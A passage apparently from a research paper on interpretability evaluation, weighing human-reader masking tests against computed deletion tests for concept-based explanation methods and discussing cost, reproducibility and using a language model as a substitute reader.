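The rankings in *NeurFlow*, *FaCT* and the CLIP experiment come directly from calculations, so their deletion tests show whether an algorithm found influential parts of a network, but not whether a person would learn which parts those are from an explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable their concepts were, but didn't ask them to work out which concepts had influenced a prediction. In the masking test, a text that omits the important neuron, or describes it too vaguely for anyone to recognise, loses points even if the scores behind it were perfect.

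Using readers makes the test harder to repeat. A program with fixed settings ranks the same concepts in the same order each time, while two people may choose different neurons after reading the same sentence. Publishing every reader's choices would let other researchers rerun the masking with another replacement value, or measure the margin, without recruiting anyone.

Reading many explanations also takes a long time. If a reader needs two minutes per explanation, comparing three methods on the 5,000 pictures of the CLIP experiment would take 500 hours, or 1,000 hours with two readers per explanation. The same comparison on the 400 pictures in *FaCT* would take 40 hours with one reader per explanation, which is manageable. Calculation can take a lot of computing too, since one of the rankings in *FaCT* took more than 32,000 runs of the network for each picture.

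A language model could replace the human readers, much as CheXagent replaced the people who covered parts of X-rays. With a fixed version and settings, its choices would be much easier to reproduce, and it could read thousands of explanations. But it might be better than people at matching a phrase to a label, or at guessing which patterns usually belong to a class. Researchers would need to compare its choices with those of human readers on the same sample of explanations, and again when both see only the class name.
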